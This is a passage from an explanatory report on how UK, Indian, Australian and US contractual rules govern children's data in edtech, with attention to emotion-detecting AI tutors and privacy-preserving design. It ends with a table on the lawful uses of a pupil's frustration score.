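That assumes the school understands the software. In *A step towards clarity*, Atabey, Hooper and colleagues welcomed the ICO's guidance but reported that companies had called themselves processors when schools could neither understand nor control what the software did with the data. They added that optional features make it harder to separate the school's purposes from the company's. The ICO's audit found that most of the providers it examined had made the same mistake, so the Code probably covers many more school products than their makers think.

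### The 2025 Act and the planned codes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put part of the Code's approach into statute. Its main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Main UK Data (Use and Access) Act Provisions Enter into Force* (2026). A controller that provides an online service likely to be used by children must now take account of three "children's higher protection matters", which A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* (2026) sets out:

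- how the service can best protect and support children
- that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights
- that children have different needs at different ages and stages of development

The Act requires companies to consider these matters but not to reach a particular outcome. The ICO thinks a company that follows the Children's Code will probably meet the new duty. Like the Code, the duty applies to controllers that provide online services, so it doesn't cover a company that acts only as a school's processor. The ICO merely suggests that other organisations which regularly handle children's data consider the same matters.

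A&O Shearman reports that, under the ICO's May 2026 guidance, organisations should avoid profiling children "wherever possible" and should share a child's data only for a compelling reason. Under the guidance, selling the data is unlikely to qualify.

Two further codes are planned. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code on AI and automated decisions, and the code must cover children's data, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The ICO is also working with the government on legislation that would require a code for edtech. Neither code was in force by early December. The edtech code could matter more to pupils because it could set standards for companies that work only on a school's instructions.

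### India's ban on tracking children

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act bans tracking children outright instead of asking companies to weigh children's interests. It also bans any use of data that is likely to harm a child's well-being. A company that breaks its duties to children can be fined up to ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees), according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

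The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) remove much of this protection by exempting schools' educational and safety activities from both the parental consent requirement and the ban on tracking. Since the rules don't mention emotions, an Indian school could argue that it may use a webcam to score students' boredom without asking anyone. The ban on harming a child's well-being would still apply, but someone would have to show that the scoring was likely to do harm.

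The definition of an educational institution is also broad, covering any "institution of learning that imparts education", and a large online tutoring company might claim to be one. The Indian law firm Fox Mandal has asked whether the exemptions as a whole are excessive. They are excessive for schools, because an exemption for recording answers and attendance would have met most ordinary needs.

These duties don't bind anyone until May 2027, when the rules on children's data take effect. The government proposed a faster timetable in January 2026, but the Takshashila Institution (2026) doesn't list the provisions on children among those affected.

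### Australia's draft code

Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code would cover some software that the British code does not. It would apply to services that under-18s are likely to use and to services mainly concerned with children's activities. Read, Gordon and colleagues (2026) say in *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code* that the second group includes school management systems.

Under the draft, a company could by default collect only information that is "strictly necessary", according to Mallesons (2026). Other uses would need time-limited consent from the child, or from a parent if the child is under 15. Children could also ask a company to destroy their information. The draft requires companies to assess children's best interests, but DLA Piper (2026) describes the draft's model as consent-based. The familiar problems with consent would remain for anything beyond what is strictly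 necessary, since a parent may agree to a notice she hasn't read.

The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, must register the final code by 10 December 2026. It had apparently not done so by 5 December. The code may not take effect when it is registered, because the draft published in March left the start date blank.

### Microsoft's agreement with American teachers

American schools have no equivalent code, so a teachers' union negotiated a contract. In September 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body that the American Federation of Teachers set up with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars Microsoft from selling student data, using it for advertising or training AI on it, with a narrow exception for safety and security. It also bans companion features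 designed to make students emotionally dependent.

The agreement also prohibits keystroke logging, continuous attention monitoring, gaze tracking and emotional inference, but a school district can permit any of them in writing. A pupil's protection from emotion sensing therefore still depends on consent, in this case the district's. The prohibitions do not apply to Speaker Coach, a Microsoft tool that gives students feedback on their public speaking.

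Microsoft's student privacy agreement covers only generative AI products designed mainly for education, so it excludes general office software, even if a school gives every pupil an account. Microsoft may use de-identified records of how people use its tools to improve products, but not to train generative models. In *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Sparks (2026) warns that AI models can often re-identify people by combining scattered details, although nobody has tested this on student data.

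Accounts differ on whether schools have to ask for these protections. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the standards would apply from 1 November to all schools with Microsoft contracts, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). Under the text, Microsoft has to offer the protections to districts that request them. K-12 Dive reports that districts can add them without renegotiating. A district that wants to rely on the terms should check that its own contract includes them.

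Once they are, the district can enforce them. It can end the contract if Microsoft fails to fix a serious breach, and can seek damages under the contract or the law. The academy can also enforce the agreement, but it normally has to give Microsoft reasonable time to fix the problem before withdrawing its endorsement. Parents and pupils aren't parties, so a family would usually have to persuade the district to act. The agreement lasts two years and Microsoft can end it on 60 days' notice, but the bans on selling data and training on it continue afterwards.

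This agreement is still better than most districts could have negotiated alone. Its main weakness is that it binds only one company. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Associated Press that they were discussing similar terms, while Google, the largest supplier to American schools, did not respond. Josh Golin of the campaign group Fairplay also fears that schools will treat a good privacy agreement as a reason to use the product.

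### Designing a tutor that holds less data

A contract restricts what a company does with the data it holds, but a system's design can keep the company from holding that data at all.

Suppose an AI tutor uses a girl's webcam to check for frustration. At 30 frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 pictures of her in twenty minutes. If software on her laptop analyses each picture and deletes it at once, the company might receive only 40 scores, one for every thirty seconds. If the laptop also chooses the tutor's response, the company might receive only a record that the tutor offered two hints. In either case, a hacker who broke into the company's servers would find no pictures of her.

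On-device processing doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and a teacher who can see the girl's screen may still see the result. An update could start uploading the video without the family noticing. A company that never receives the data also can't easily check whether its detector fails autistic pupils, so it would have to run a separate test with volunteers.

Deleting the scores at the end of the lesson prevents anyone from reusing them three years later, but decisions based on them can remain in effect. If the tutor gave the girl easier work because it scored her as frustrated, her record will still show a month of easy exercises. She also can't dispute a score after it is deleted, so a school that acts on a score should keep it until she has had a chance to object. Some laws prevent early deletion. India's rules will require companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a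 year, even if the user deletes her account. Under the Microsoft agreement, deletion from active systems can take up to 180 days after a district requests it.

Keeping emotion sensing off by default protects families who never open the settings, probably most families. But someone can still turn it on, and in a school one administrator may do so for thousands of pupils at once. A safer design would require the school to turn it on for each pupil separately and record why, and would let the pupil turn it off again. At home, asking a family to turn it on is another request for consent, but a family that ignores the request loses nothing.

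### Whether the standard is too vague

A company can argue that almost any feature is in a child's best interests. For example, it can argue that frustration detection might help her learn. If regulators can't say in advance what the best-interests standard rules out, honest companies won't know what they can build, and the uncertainty will give dishonest companies an excuse.

The best interests principle usually applies alongside more precise rules. For example, an inspector can check that profiling is off by default by creating an account. The principle then matters mostly for exceptions, such as whether a company has a compelling reason to turn profiling on. That judgement is still vague, but lawyers regularly work with terms like "reasonable", and regulators' decisions gradually make them clearer.

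Vague duties have caused more trouble in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking part of California's design code, which legislators had modelled on the British one. That part would have required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and the court thought this probably violated free speech rights. A duty that concerns only the collection and use of data is easier to define and defend.

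Some evidence suggests that design codes change products. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the ICO, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. They announced the most, 42, in 2021, the year the Children's Code took full effect. That year TikTok made accounts of users under 16 private by default, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. Other laws and bad publicity were also pushing the companies to make such changes, so they can't all be attributed to the Code, and the announcements don't show that children were better off. Edtech seems to have changed less. At least three years after the Code took full effect, the ICO's auditors found that most providers couldn't show how children's privacy had shaped their products.

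### Teenagers who can decide for themselves

A 16-year-old preparing for exams may fully understand what a frustration detector does and want to use one. A duty she can't waive gives her no more say than a seven-year-old, which is hard to reconcile with the Convention's idea of evolving capacities.

The strength of this objection depends on the duty. The Children's Code sets the default but usually lets the child change it, and companies must take account of the different needs of different ages. India's ban leaves her no choice, even if she and her parents both want the detector. Kennedy (2026) makes a related criticism in *What India's Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right*. He thinks the country's reliance on parental consent becomes a problem when that consent is the only route to access.

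A duty that nobody can waive is easiest to justify for risks that users can't check, such as poor security, and for risks to other people. But a user should be free to try an emotion detector that runs on her own laptop, keeps no record and films nobody else.

### Checking ages

To treat children differently, a company has to know which users are children. It may ask every user for identity documents or a face scan, so a law meant to reduce data collection could increase it. Australia's draft is open to this criticism because it requires age assurance for all users, according to the National Law Review (2026). Mallesons reports that companies would have to take reasonable steps to establish a user's age before collecting personal information. This is hard to do literally because an age linked to an account is itself personal information. Age checks also don't always work. iTnews' *Australia's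 teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle* (2026) reports a study that found problems with age checks under the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

The British Code offers a way round the problem by letting a company either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that fits the risk or give everyone the protection meant for children. For a maths tutor, the second option has few drawbacks. An adult relearning fractions loses nothing important if frustration detection stays off until she turns it on. When the tutor is used in class, the school already knows its pupils' ages. Under the Microsoft agreement, it can keep that information to itself and choose which products to enable for each age group.

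Some age checks are still necessary. A company that relies on consent at home has to find out whether the child is under 13 and, if so, whether the person consenting is her parent. The more a tutor can do without optional data, the less often the company has to make these checks.

### Costs for small companies

Rules of this kind can strengthen the large companies whose power over schools causes much of the problem, because those companies can spread the cost of complying over more pupils. If an impact assessment and the related legal advice cost £20,000, that is 2p per pupil for a company with a million pupils but £40 per pupil for a start-up with 500, which may be more than the start-up charges.

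The Microsoft agreement partly supports the objection. It requires participating companies to hold or be working towards four independent certifications and to pay for outside security tests every year. Even Microsoft doesn't yet have one of the four, a certificate for managing AI, which it expects to get by the end of 2027. If districts required the same of every company, a five-person company with a good AI tutor might never get it into classrooms.

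Small companies should not be exempt, because a company of five people can hold the records of a hundred thousand children. Making compliance cheaper would be better. Atabey and colleagues point to a proposal for standard contract terms and a certification scheme, which would save each school and company from starting from scratch. A small company can also avoid much of the cost by collecting less data. For example, if its tutor has no camera, it does not have to assess the use of one. Some cost will remain, and it is fair to expect companies that handle children's data to bear it.

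### A frustration detector under UK rules

Suppose the company behind the fractions tutor wants to detect frustration from the way pupils type. This would be illegal in an EU school. The United Kingdom has no such ban, but in 2022 the ICO said it had yet to see any emotion-detecting AI that satisfied data protection law. Because the feature profiles children, the school must assess the risks before launch if the company acts only on the school's instructions, and the company must do so if it sells the tutor to families.

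The assessment would have to show that typing adds something to what the tutor already knows, such as three wrong answers in a row. If it did, the rules would probably apply as follows:

| Use of the frustration score | Tutor provided by an English school | Tutor downloaded at home |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a hint, then delete the score | Probably lawful, if the school has told pupils in plain language | Probably lawful, if the feature is off until the family turns it on |
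| Send an adult a weekly report | Hard to justify, because a teacher can act on wrong answers instead | Hard to justify; the child would at least have to know about it |
| Keep the scores for years | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Train a better detector | Only with the school's authorisation and the company's own legal basis; the Children's Code then applies | Only with a legal basis for this use, and preferably as a separate choice |
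| Sell the scores to advertisers | Unlawful in practice | Unlawful in practice |

If the company relied on consent for use at home, it would need a parent's permission, but even that permission would not make it lawful to keep the scores for years.

The company could avoid nearly all of this by offering a hint after the third wrong answer. It already has those answers, and it wouldn't need to record how she types.
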